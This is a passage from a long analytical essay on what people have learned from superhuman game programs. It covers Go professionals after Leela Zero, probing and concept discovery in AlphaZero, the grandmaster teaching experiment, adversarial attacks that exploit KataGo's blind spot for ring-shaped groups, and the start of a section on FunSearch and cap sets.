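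The gap between the professionals' moves and the program's choices barely shrank after AlphaGo's victory, but it shrank markedly after Leela Zero came out, mostly in each player's first 50 moves. Each player's 51st to 140th moves showed no visible improvement over the period before AI.

South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group. Men serve for 18 to 24 months, and players in the army had little or no access to Go programs. Their gap stayed roughly flat after October 2017, while that of players with access fell. This suggests that access to the programs mattered, not just general excitement about AI. However, soldiers also have less time to study, miss ordinary practice and contact with other people, and can play in a tournament at most once a month, so lack of access to programs such as Leela Zero may not explain the whole difference.

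Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned from the AI's reasoning and not from its actions alone, but the word "reasoning" could mislead here. Leela Zero displays numbers and sequences of moves, and as Choi and colleagues note, such a program does not explain why one choice is better than another. A player who thinks that a suggested move has an obvious refutation can enter the refutation, see the program's reply, and then change one stone to find out whether the reply still works. After enough of these tests, the player may be able to put a reason into their own words, using the program's replies as evidence.

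The timing also has a simpler explanation. From late 2017, every professional could practise at any hour against a superhuman opponent that marked every mistake. Such practice can improve play even if the machine's play contains no new ideas. Choi and colleagues cite a study by Gaessler and Piezunka of early chess computers, which reached Western European players from 1977 and Soviet players only from 1989. Those machines were weaker than the best humans, yet players who had lacked good training partners improved by using them.

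## Concepts extracted from AlphaZero's network

A game record contains a program's moves but not how it chose them, so researchers at DeepMind looked inside the network of AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing against itself. This single network performs the functions of AlphaGo's policy and value networks. Chess suits this research because players have been writing down its concepts for centuries, and researchers can compare the network with those concepts.

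### Looking for familiar concepts

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* whether the network had developed the concepts that human players use. They defined a concept as a function that takes a chess position and returns a number. "Bishop pair", for example, returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. "Mobility" scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other side's. They took many of these functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written formulas for king safety, threats and so on. They also wrote 116 themselves.

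For each concept they trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept's value from the activations in one layer of the network:

prediction = w · z + b

Here z is the list of the layer's 16,384 activations, w is a list with one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The product w · z is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the formula's result into a probability. Training adjusts w and b but does not change the network, and a penalty on large weights pushes most weights to zero. McGrath and colleagues trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on positions not used in training.

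The board position determines the value of each concept, so the information is always present in some form. The 2021 preprint of the study compares this to an image with scrambled pixels, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder for a person to understand. To test whether the trained network makes the information easier to read, McGrath and colleagues also ran their probes on the raw input and on a network with random weights. For many concepts, the probes on these two baselines did poorly, while probes on the trained network did well.

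For many concepts, accuracy stayed low for roughly the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then rose quickly. Within the trained network, it rose from layer to layer and usually levelled off after about the tenth of 20 layers. McGrath and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts AlphaZero's estimate of who will win from how many more or fewer pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one side has than the other. After 128,000 steps, the weights in this formula were close to the piece values that beginners learn. This adds to the evidence from the openings AlphaZero rediscovered.

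However, AlphaZero's first moves became less varied during training, while those of human players became more varied over the centuries. The researchers measured this variety in bits, where a choice among 2ⁿ equally likely moves counts as n bits. The untrained network gave all 20 possible first moves about the same probability, which is 4.32 bits. By the end of training the figure was 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. In recorded human games, it rose from 0.33 bits between 1400 and 1800, when one move dominated, to 1.87 bits in top play at the end of the 20th century, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves.

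Chance also affected what AlphaZero preferred. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, many players today consider two replies for Black equally good on the third move. Four training runs, which differed only in their random starting point, gave them these probabilities:

| Training run | Knight to f6 | Pawn to a6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

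A strong preference in one network can therefore be an accident of training rather than a discovery about chess. The familiar concepts were more stable. McGrath and colleagues found that they developed in much the same way in a second training run. Anyone who finds an unfamiliar concept in AlphaZero can likewise check whether it appears in a network from another run.

### Why probes could not find unfamiliar ones

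A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, not that the network uses that information. For example, a probe can read Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which concerns the mix of pieces on each side, from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs. The score also contributes almost nothing to predicting AlphaZero's estimate of who will win.

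A more basic limitation is that a probe can't be trained to detect a concept until someone has written a function for it. McGrath and colleagues concluded from the levelling-off after the tenth layer that their concepts covered only the earlier part of the network. They suggested that the later layers were either choosing moves or computing something not on their list.

Other results also suggest a gap between the list and the network. As AlphaZero became stronger, its activations matched Stockfish's formula for threats more closely at first, then less closely. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's score for material also became harder to predict from the later layers. AlphaZero may have found a better idea of material, or its later layers may drop information once they no longer need it.

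AlphaZero's activations can also be studied without a list of known concepts. One method breaks them down into a small number of recurring patterns, which a person can then inspect. Some of the patterns made sense to people, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained. A pattern that nobody can explain might be a new concept, a mixture of several old ones, or an intermediate step in a calculation.

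### Knowledge that only the machine has

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts without starting from a human list. They write H for human knowledge and M for machine knowledge, and argue that most research studies the overlap between the two. They set out to find concepts in M − H, the machine knowledge that humans lack.

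"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" names three possible sources of superhuman play: more computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. For simplicity, it calls the last two "superhuman knowledge". A new connection between two familiar concepts therefore belongs to M − H (what the machine represents and people do not), and so does move 37, the paper's main example. The definition is reasonable for teaching chess players something useful. But it covers both better answers within a frame and additions to the frame, so finding something in M − H does not by itself establish a new frame.

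Here, a concept means a unit of knowledge, represented by a concept vector, which is a direction in the activations of one layer of the network. Finding this vector takes three steps.

1. They take two versions of AlphaZero that differ by 75 Elo points and go through AlphaZero's games, keeping positions where the two versions prefer different moves. By the usual Elo formula, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one, counting a draw as half a win. Whatever makes the difference in such a position, AlphaZero probably learned it late in training.
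2. They run MCTS from each position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero chooses with lines that it considered and rated lower. They ignore pairs that the search rated about equally, because the choice between those may be arbitrary.
3. They look for the sparsest vector that gives the chosen line a higher score than the rejected ones at every step.

In mathematical terms, the third step is:

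minimise ‖v‖₁ 

subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every t ≤ T and every j ≤ T̃

Here v is the concept vector, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Making this sum small tends to make most entries zero, which fits the idea that a unit of knowledge should contain nothing irrelevant. z⁺(t) is the list of activations after t steps of the chosen line, and z⁻(t, j) is the corresponding list for a rejected line that branches off at depth j. The lines have length T, and the greatest depth at which they may branch is T̃ = T − 5.

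This version describes plans that bring something about, such as more active pieces. Plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, use the reverse inequality.

As written, the problem can be solved by setting every entry of v to zero, which makes both sides of each inequality zero and ‖v‖₁ as small as possible. This solution is useless, so a working version has to exclude it, for example by requiring the chosen line to score at least 1 point more than the rejected one. The made-up example below uses that margin, with only three activations, two steps and one rejected line.

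| | Chosen minus rejected, step 1 | Chosen minus rejected, step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation 1 | +2 | +2 |
| Activation 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Activation 3 | −1 | +1 |

The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the chosen line an advantage of 1 at both steps. Activations 2 and 3 each favour the chosen line at one step and the rejected line at the other, so the method gives them zero weight.

In the real problem, layer 19 alone has 16,384 activations, while lines of ten steps would give only a few dozen inequalities. Many vectors can satisfy so few inequalities, and the sparsest may fit one position by coincidence. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their vectors apply only to a single position or represent concepts that people already know. The method therefore depends heavily on the filters that follow.

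### Can another network learn it?

The first filter removes vectors that do not help another player. For each vector, Schut and colleagues search for prototypes, which are other positions where the vector also scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one at every step. They randomly split these prototypes into a training set and a test set.

The student is the latest version of AlphaZero from partway through training that agrees with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes, so it can play chess but probably hasn't learned the concept. The student then learns to match the final network's move probabilities on the training set. Its score is how often it agrees with the final network's first choice on the test set.

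Control students learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games, because any lesson from a much stronger player might help. Students that learned from prototypes improved more on new prototypes than the control students did. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on them as AlphaZero did after a further 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors.

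This is good evidence that the surviving prototypes are useful lessons, but weaker evidence that each set teaches one particular idea. A set that taught only a narrow concept should help mainly with positions that involve that concept, but students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. Perhaps the prototypes are simply more instructive positions in general.

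In the examples that Schut and colleagues plot, the student is too weak for its progress to show that a concept is advanced, let alone that people lack it. The student is AlphaZero after 16,000 training steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the probing study, had examined games by AlphaZero at that stage and found its understanding of material crude. It also lost all 100 games against the version with 32,000 steps. The two studies may have used different training runs, but a student at this level still has a lot of ordinary chess to learn.

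### Does it occur in human games?

The second filter is meant to test whether a concept is new to people. Schut and colleagues first compared AlphaZero's games as a whole with grandmaster games. They fed 17,184 positions from each set into AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of each set's activations in every layer. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to build up all the activations. An activation that is always the sum of two others, for instance, does not add to the rank.

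| | Grandmaster games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 |

Schut and colleagues searched for concepts in layers 19 and 23 because the ranks in those layers are higher for AlphaZero's games than for human games. They argue that the higher ranks are not due to AlphaZero's games being longer and possibly containing more varied positions, because the rank of the input is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games.

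They then gave each vector a novelty score. For each set of games, they calculate a list of standard directions, called basis vectors, from which they can build up the activations. They then try to reconstruct the concept vector from the first k directions of each list:

novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games)

The error is the squared length of the difference between the vector and its best possible reconstruction. A positive score means AlphaZero's games reconstruct the vector better. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter.

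Together, the two filters leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates:

1,000 × (1 − 0.976) × (1 − 0.271) ≈ 17

Nearly all the selection happens in the first filter, which tests whether a concept is useful to a weaker network. The novelty filter passes nearly three quarters of the concepts it receives.

### What the novelty score can establish

The score is the difference between two errors, and neither error has to meet a threshold. If the directions from human games leave an error of 0.36 and those from AlphaZero's games leave an error of 0.35, the score is 0.01. This is positive, even though the human games account for the vector almost as well as AlphaZero's do. A vector can therefore pass even if it is also present in human play.

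The comparison also favours AlphaZero's games, because the vectors come from positions in those games. Directions that summarise the same kind of games should fit the vectors better, whether or not the vectors represent anything new. One way to measure this advantage would be to extract vectors from grandmaster games by the same method and score them. If most of their scores were negative, the score would largely reflect where a vector came from.

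Another difficulty is that AlphaZero's own network encodes both sets of games. The human set therefore records how the network represents positions that grandmasters reached, which is different from what grandmasters know. A concept that everybody knows could look new because it rarely appears in grandmaster games. Checkmates, for example, are rare because grandmasters usually resign first. A concept that people lack could also look familiar, because the network may detect an opportunity in a grandmaster game that both players missed, and the human set would then contain the corresponding activations.

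The difference in rank has a similar weakness. At least 412 independent directions in layer 19 (8,269 − 7,857) occur in AlphaZero's games but not in the human ones. Subtracting the ranks doesn't show whether other directions occur only in the human games. A new direction also need not be a new concept. Suppose one activation measures how much material a player has given up and another measures how exposed the opponent's king is. If people give up material only in proportion to how exposed the king is, the two activations always rise together and have a rank of 1. If AlphaZero also gives up material when the king is safe, they vary separately and have a rank of 2, even though chess players already know both quantities. The rank of the input need not change, because the same pieces can stand on the same squares in different combinations.

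The method also assumes that a concept is a single direction, which a weighted sum can detect. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption but point out that it has worked well in many networks. If it is wrong for some concepts, the method will probably miss them. The assumption also means that people decided in advance what form a discovery could take. They supplied the representation (a direction), the search procedure (the optimisation) and the evaluators (the two filters), while AlphaZero supplied the activations and the preferences between lines of play.

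### What the surviving concepts look like

In one of the prototypes, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This relieves pressure on the king and gives Black time to organise a defence, but AlphaZero evaluates it as the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

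Another prototype comes from an opening in which AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5 instead of the natural e3, a square near the centre. This provokes Black into advancing a pawn to attack the bishop, which weakens the area around Black's king. The bishop then retreats to e3. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, 9 points for 6 on the usual scale. White is then better, but would be losing if the black pawn were still on its original square.

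Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are old ideas, but using them together in a quiet position for a long-term advantage is surprising. The same vector covers another puzzle, in which White moves its queen to d2 and prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. Of the four parts, only the description of the result is missing here.

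They tried to fill this gap with a graph that links the new vectors to concepts with human labels. The strength of a link depends on how closely two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The vector behind these two puzzles is linked to "recapture" and to "space", the territory in which a side's pieces can move freely. The concept is more likely to appear when White has little space, and White tends to have more space afterwards. The graph helps a player understand what the plan is for, but it does so by relating the new concept to familiar ones.

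### Familiar concepts with different weights

Schut and colleagues favour a modest explanation, that people learn which concepts matter in which kinds of position and stop considering the others, while AlphaZero has formed its own associations. For example, it gives less importance to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They also mention that goals differ, since a human player may choose a plan because the opponent is tired or short of time, whereas AlphaZero was trained to find the best move.

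As with professional Go after AlphaGo, the main difference concerns the value of familiar ideas, which in Wiggins's terms is a change of technique.

Schut and colleagues make a stronger claim in the journal abstract of their study, where they refer to "machine-unique knowledge", than in an abstract on the website of their Oxford research group. In the website abstract, they report that all four grandmasters who trained on the puzzles improved, and they take this to suggest that the concepts are "at the frontier of human understanding". The website wording fits the evidence better, because something at the frontier may be a familiar idea in a position where people rarely think of it.

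Schut and colleagues point out that any description in words will resemble existing concepts, because words refer to existing concepts, and that a new concept might need a new term. They are right, so the links to "space" and "recapture" don't rule out novelty. Kekulé's ring was new even though it consisted of ordinary carbon atoms. But the same argument could be used to defend any claim of novelty, so it isn't evidence for this one.

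Better evidence is that one vector can pick out positions that look unrelated to people, and that a student network that practises on some of them improves on the rest. This suggests a useful regularity that has no name. To test whether familiar concepts already capture it, researchers could build the best weighted combination of the concepts from the probing study for each vector, then use it to tell chosen lines from rejected ones in new prototypes. If the combination does as well as the vector, the new concept is a combination of familiar ones. If it does much worse, even when more complicated combinations are allowed, the vector contains something that the existing vocabulary expresses badly or not at all.

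### Later work on chess networks

More recent studies mostly concern Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines a Leela network with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can replace those on one square with activations from a slightly altered position and observe how the preferred move changes. Replacing activations tests whether the network uses the information they contain, which a probe cannot do.

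Jenner and colleagues had earlier found that Leela's network represents future moves even without a search, which prompted several follow-ups. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override this look-ahead. If so, finding a mechanism inside a network is not enough to predict its moves.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies a method from language-model research to a Leela network. The method replaces parts of the network with layers in which only a few features are active at a time, in the hope that each feature will have a single meaning. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) mentions that one component of a smaller network, Maia-3, suppresses aimless knight moves.

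These studies show how a network computes its moves in more detail than the probes did. They concern things chess players already discuss, such as planning ahead and pointless knight moves, and they use features and circuits, which are already standard tools for interpretability researchers. The studies therefore strengthen the evidence that chess networks contain familiar concepts but add little to the case for unfamiliar ones.

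### A human concept that Go programs lacked

A Go program can play at a superhuman level without understanding everything people understand about the game. Superhuman strength also doesn't necessarily mean that a program understands something people do not.

In Go, connected stones of the same colour form a group and share their liberties, the empty points next to them. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo's weaknesses rather than to play Go well. The program lets KataGo surround some of the program's stones with a ring-shaped group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo appears to build a decisive lead, but it fails to detect the danger and loses the whole ring. An expert player on the research team judged that a human would easily see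 and avoid the trap.

The attacking program lost some games, in which KataGo broke through the encirclement by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the ring to another of its groups. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs like KataGo struggle to judge the status of ring-shaped groups, which are normally very rare.

Human players can trace the connected stones in a ring, count the empty points and see that the group is in danger without a special rule for rings, even if they have never met one before. KataGo correctly judges whether groups are safe in nearly every position that arises in ordinary games, but it fails on rings. Its judgement resembles the rule that identified squarefree numbers using a short list of squares and failed at 121.

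Defending against the attack has proved difficult. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original attack, tested three defences: training on hand-made positions with rings, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood attackers trained specifically against the improved program. Most of the reliable attacks were again variations on the ring. If KataGo had learned the general concept from the extra training, new variations should not have worked so well. The different type of network also failed, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to one design.

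In Schut and colleagues' notation, the ability to judge ring-shaped groups belonged to H − M. A player can have one concept and lack another, so M − H need not be empty, but playing strength is poor evidence for either. Some of AlphaZero's vectors may also be shortcuts of the same kind, which work in the positions AlphaZero usually reaches and fail elsewhere. The students' tests could not detect this, because the test positions came from the same source as the training positions.

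Chess960 could help test whether the vectors that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero represent ideas about chess or habits of AlphaZero's own games. In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are useless, but almost all the rules stay the same. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) studies a network that plays standard chess without search at a rating of 2750, which is grandmaster level. In Chess960 it drops closer to amateur level. That network was trained on Stockfish's evaluations rather than through self-play, so AlphaZero might do better. Schut and colleagues used only standard positions. If one of their vectors still distinguished good plans from bad ones in Chess960, it would be much more likely to represent an idea about chess than a habit.

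## The experiment that taught AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters

The tests with a student network showed that a weaker program could learn from the prototypes. To find out whether people could too, Schut and colleagues turned prototypes into puzzles for four of the world's best chess players. They measured what each player could do before and after one short lesson, whereas game records show how players change over years of studying with machines.

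*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, names the four participants in its acknowledgements. They are Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion who co-wrote the probing study; Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion in 2024; Hou Yifan, a former women's world champion; and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, a former world champion in blitz, a fast form of chess. The published scores are anonymous. Kramnik had also co-written other papers on AlphaZero, so at least one participant already knew its style well.

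### The lesson and the scores

The experiment had three phases, which the grandmasters completed at home.

1. Each grandmaster had two hours to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They chose a move for every puzzle and summarised their thinking in writing.
2. They spent an hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, including the continuations it had calculated.
3. They had two hours to solve new puzzles from the same concepts.

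The grandmasters had, on average, 7.5 to 10 minutes per puzzle in the tests and 4 or 5 minutes to study each solution. Each was given a different set of concepts, 13 in total, because Schut and colleagues couldn't tell in advance which ones people would be able to learn.

Chess coaches also teach with sets of puzzles on a theme, but the theme usually has a name. Here the grandmasters saw no labels and had to work out what the examples had in common.

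An answer was correct only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move for the right reasons. Mentioning the move but choosing another earned no credit. This rule makes lucky guesses less of a problem, but someone has to judge the reasoning, and a judge who knows which phase an answer comes from might be more generous to answers from later phases.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
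|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The percentages come from the preprint and the counts from the journal version. For the fourth grandmaster, the journal version lists 7 of 15 after the lesson, but both its stated improvement of 6 percentage points and the preprint's 44% fit 7 of 16.

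The grandmaster with the lowest first score gained the most, and the one with the highest gained the least. This doesn't mean that the lowest scorer was the best learner, because a very low score is often partly bad luck, which tends not to repeat.

### Could the gain be luck?

Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random between the tests before and after the lesson, without matching them for difficulty, so the second test could have been easier by chance. If nobody learned anything, and the 37 puzzles the grandmasters solved were the ones they could already solve, a random division would put 24 or more of those puzzles in the second test only about 2% of the time.

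Luck matters much more for a single concept. Suppose a player can solve four of a concept's eight puzzles. There are 70 ways to divide the eight into two tests of four. In 17 of them, the second test contains at least three of the puzzles the player can solve, so the player seems to improve by two or more. In another 17, the player seems to get worse by two or more.

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported gain is about seven times its standard error of 0.12, which estimates how much the average would vary by chance.

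That standard error seems too small. The total gain was 11 puzzles. The most even set of changes that fits these results is +2 for five concepts, +1 for three, 0 for three and −1 for two. The squares of these changes add up to 25, which gives:

standard error = √[(25 − 11²/13) / (12 × 13)] ≈ 0.32

Any other set of changes that fits would give a larger standard error, so the gain is at most 2.7 times its standard error. That still makes luck an unlikely explanation. The grandmasters probably did get better at the test, but it is harder to say what they learned.

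### A bishop move and a rejected pawn move

One grandmaster was taught the concept behind the two puzzles described earlier, in which AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5 and a queen to d2. The grandmaster had missed both moves before the lesson.

In the bishop puzzle, the grandmaster played the bishop straight to e3, which brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero's detour through g5 leads to the same position, except that a black pawn has advanced from h7 to h6.

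The pawn's position becomes important a few moves later. The players exchange knights, and White's queen captures a pawn in the centre. Black then moves a knight so that the bishop behind it attacks the queen. White leaves the queen where it is and captures the knight. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White recaptures with a bishop. The queen sacrifice works because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable.

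*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, agrees that after the sacrifice White is better with the pawn on h6 and Black is much better with it on h7. It also gives a simpler reason to provoke the pawn to h6. After the grandmaster's natural move, Black can exchange a pair of knights and prepare to advance the f-pawn, which leads to a good position. That plan is weaker with the h-pawn on h6.

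On this concept, the grandmaster scored 0 of 4 before the lesson and 2 of 4 afterwards. The blog post questions how much of such improvement comes from learning concepts. It argues that people often know an idea and notice it in a position, but don't play the move because they miss an important reply several moves later. They may also find it harder to weigh ideas against each other than to come up with them. AlphaZero calculates better, so a grandmaster who misses its move may already know the concept behind it.

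This is a good objection to treating the misses as evidence of missing concepts. It explains the improvement less well, because nobody becomes much better at calculation in an hour. However, a player who has just seen several strange sacrifices work may be more willing to calculate the next one instead of dismissing it.

After seeing the solution to the queen puzzle, the grandmaster called the queen move useful because it stops a knight move, protects a pawn and prepares a pawn advance, which are all ordinary chess reasons. The grandmaster described only the later advance of the pawn in front of White's king as "not natural".

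The preprint also describes a failure in another puzzle, where AlphaZero chose to advance White's leftmost pawn to a4 on move 18 and the grandmaster rejected the move. A player who considers a move and rejects it disagrees about its value but doesn't necessarily lack the idea. The scoring treats this player the same as one who never thought of the move.

### The missing control group

Unlike the experiment with the student network, the experiment with the grandmasters had no control group. None of the grandmasters studied random positions between the tests or took both tests without a lesson.

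The grandmasters' improvement may include effects unrelated to the 13 concepts. By the second test, they had practised on 12 or 16 puzzles of the same kind. They had also seen that the answer could be a quiet move, which captures nothing and makes no immediate threat, even when an attack looked natural.

A made-up example shows how much such a hint could help. Suppose AlphaZero's move is the grandmasters' first choice in 13 of 52 puzzles and their second choice in 24. Grandmasters who learned only to distrust their first choice and always play their second would go from 13 correct answers to 24. Checking their reasoning would show that some of these answers came from the hint alone, but a strong player can often give a good reason for a good move.

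Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in the journal version and call it priming. They argue that top players should be less susceptible to it than weaker players because top players routinely look for ideas that aren't obvious. This is plausible, but it doesn't tell us how large the effect was. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the puzzles before the lesson, so a hint could have helped them with many of the others.

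The journal version adds that the puzzles were divided at random and gives the results for each concept, but it doesn't add a group that wasn't taught the concepts. It also says the sample is too small for statistical conclusions about people in general.

Schut and colleagues could have added a control without recruiting anyone else. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so after the lesson each could also have solved some of the puzzles meant for the other three. Improvement on concepts they had not studied would have shown the effect of practice and hints. The extra puzzles would have taken more of the grandmasters' time, which Schut and colleagues were trying to limit. The control would also have been imperfect, because a lesson on one concept could help with another, as the student networks' improvement on random positions suggests.

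### Agreement with AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues counted a grandmaster's answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. They did not restrict the puzzles to positions where that move was clearly better than the next best one, so a grandmaster could play an equally good move and get no credit. One position the preprint discusses was a draw and wasn't instructive. In a drawn position, several moves may keep the draw, and AlphaZero's choice among them may mean very little.

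This affects both the scores and what we can conclude from the improvement. Some of AlphaZero's preferences are accidents of training, such as which of the two replies it prefers in the Ruy Lopez. A grandmaster who learned to predict these preferences would score higher on the puzzles without playing better chess.

Researchers could use an independent engine to measure how much each answer lowers the player's chance of winning, as the studies of professional Go players did, instead of marking it right or wrong. If the grandmasters' mistakes became smaller after the lesson, they learned something about chess, but if they only agreed with AlphaZero more often, they may have just learned its habits. Schut and colleagues published the puzzles, so outsiders can check whether AlphaZero's moves are best. But they withheld the individual answers for privacy, so outsiders can't rescore the grandmasters.

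### How later work has used the result

Schut and colleagues call the experiment a "preliminary human study" on their research group's website, and describe it as a proof of concept both there and in the journal. *Maia-2* (2024), a study of a program that predicts the moves of human players at different levels, goes further and cites the experiment for the claim that AlphaZero's knowledge beyond human chess "is ultimately learnable by humans". The experiment is weak evidence for such a general claim, because it showed improved scores for only four players and had no control group.

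*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the method for finding concepts to Leela Chess Zero and releases its code. This makes further work easier because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. The paper doesn't follow up on the teaching of concepts to players, so it doesn't help explain why the grandmasters improved.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), by Dharna, Lu and colleagues, collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour. They cite the records of professional Go, and models that explain their moves in English, as ways people learn from superhuman programs. They also quote Silver, who says that top Go players now study AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences and that these have become the new norms. This is evidence that many more people than the four grandmasters reuse what programs discover, but it doesn't show how much teaching someone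 a particular concept helps.

The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's calculations but couldn't test alternatives against it. Schut and colleagues suggest making the lesson interactive, so that a grandmaster could play a rejected move and see AlphaZero's reply. An interactive lesson might have had a larger effect, since Go professionals learned much more once they could try out their own ideas on Leela Zero.

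### What the grandmasters might have learned

The grandmasters may have learned a new concept that lets them recognise a kind of position chess vocabulary doesn't distinguish. They may instead have learned to weigh familiar concepts differently, for example by worrying less about material when the opponent's king is vulnerable. Or they may have become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves.

The grandmasters' comments don't show whether the concepts were new to them. They described some ideas as "something new", but also called one a "very nice idea which is hard to spot", and a familiar idea can be hard to spot in an unusual position. The reasons given for the queen move and for rejecting the pawn move fit a difference in how considerations were weighted better than a missing concept. The scores could also reflect better guessing.

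Further tests could distinguish these explanations, because each predicts different results.

| Test after the lesson | New concept | New weighting | Better guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles from concepts the player has not studied | Little improvement | Some improvement where the same priorities matter | About as much improvement as on the studied concepts |
| Similar positions where the natural move is best | No extra mistakes | Few extra mistakes | Many extra mistakes |
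| Sorting unlabelled positions by concept | Well above chance | Near chance | Near chance |

The second test, like asking whether 121 is squarefree, uses cases where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Every puzzle in the experiment had an AlphaZero move that satisfied the conditions for the concept, so the grandmasters never had to decide whether the concept applied. The results therefore couldn't distinguish a player who had learned to prefer strange moves from one who had learned when such moves work.

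Some of the test positions could come from Chess960, the variant with a shuffled back row. The bishop puzzle arises on move 9 of a standard game, so a grandmaster might learn only a useful fact about one opening from it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* used Chess960 to test a network's concepts, and the same approach could test whether a person can apply an idea outside the openings they know.

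Telling a new concept from a new weighting of familiar ones is harder. A player may sort positions correctly because of a familiar feature, such as a vulnerable king, so the test would need positions matched on such features. Another test would have one group study AlphaZero's examples while a second group read advice that strong coaches had written in ordinary chess terms after studying the same examples. If both groups improved equally, the existing vocabulary would be enough to teach the idea. If the first group improved much more, and could also sort matched positions without being able to name what the positions had in common, that would be good evidence that those players had learned a new concept.

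## FunSearch and the symmetry that people read from its code

AlphaZero's concept vectors came without descriptions. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, instead writes short computer programs that people can read. Mathematicians who read one of these programs noticed a symmetry that was new to them, named it and used it to narrow the next search.

### Cap sets

The best-known problem FunSearch worked on concerns lists of n entries, each 0, 1 or 2. Mathematicians call such a list a vector in n dimensions. To add vectors, they add the entries in each position and keep the remainder after division by 3, so (0, 2) + (1, 2) = (1, 1). Three different vectors that add to 0 in every position form a line. A cap set is a set of vectors that contains no complete line.

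There are nine vectors in two dimensions, and these four form a cap set:

(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1)

Any fifth vector completes a line. For example, (2, 2) completes one with (0, 0) and (1, 1), because each coordinate sums to 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3. The vectors without a 2 form a cap set of size 2ⁿ in n dimensions, but larger cap sets exist from three dimensions onwards. In three dimensions, there are 8 vectors without a 2, while the vectors of the form (a, b, a² + b²) make a cap set of 9.

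Mathematicians know the largest possible size of a cap set only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 vectors, and no computer could try every subset of them. But checking a proposed cap set is easy. For each pair of vectors, a program computes the one vector that would complete a line and checks whether it is in the set. A set of 512 vectors has only 130,816 pairs. As *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out, a new record in eight dimensions is a statement that some set exists, so one example proves it.

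### How FunSearch searches

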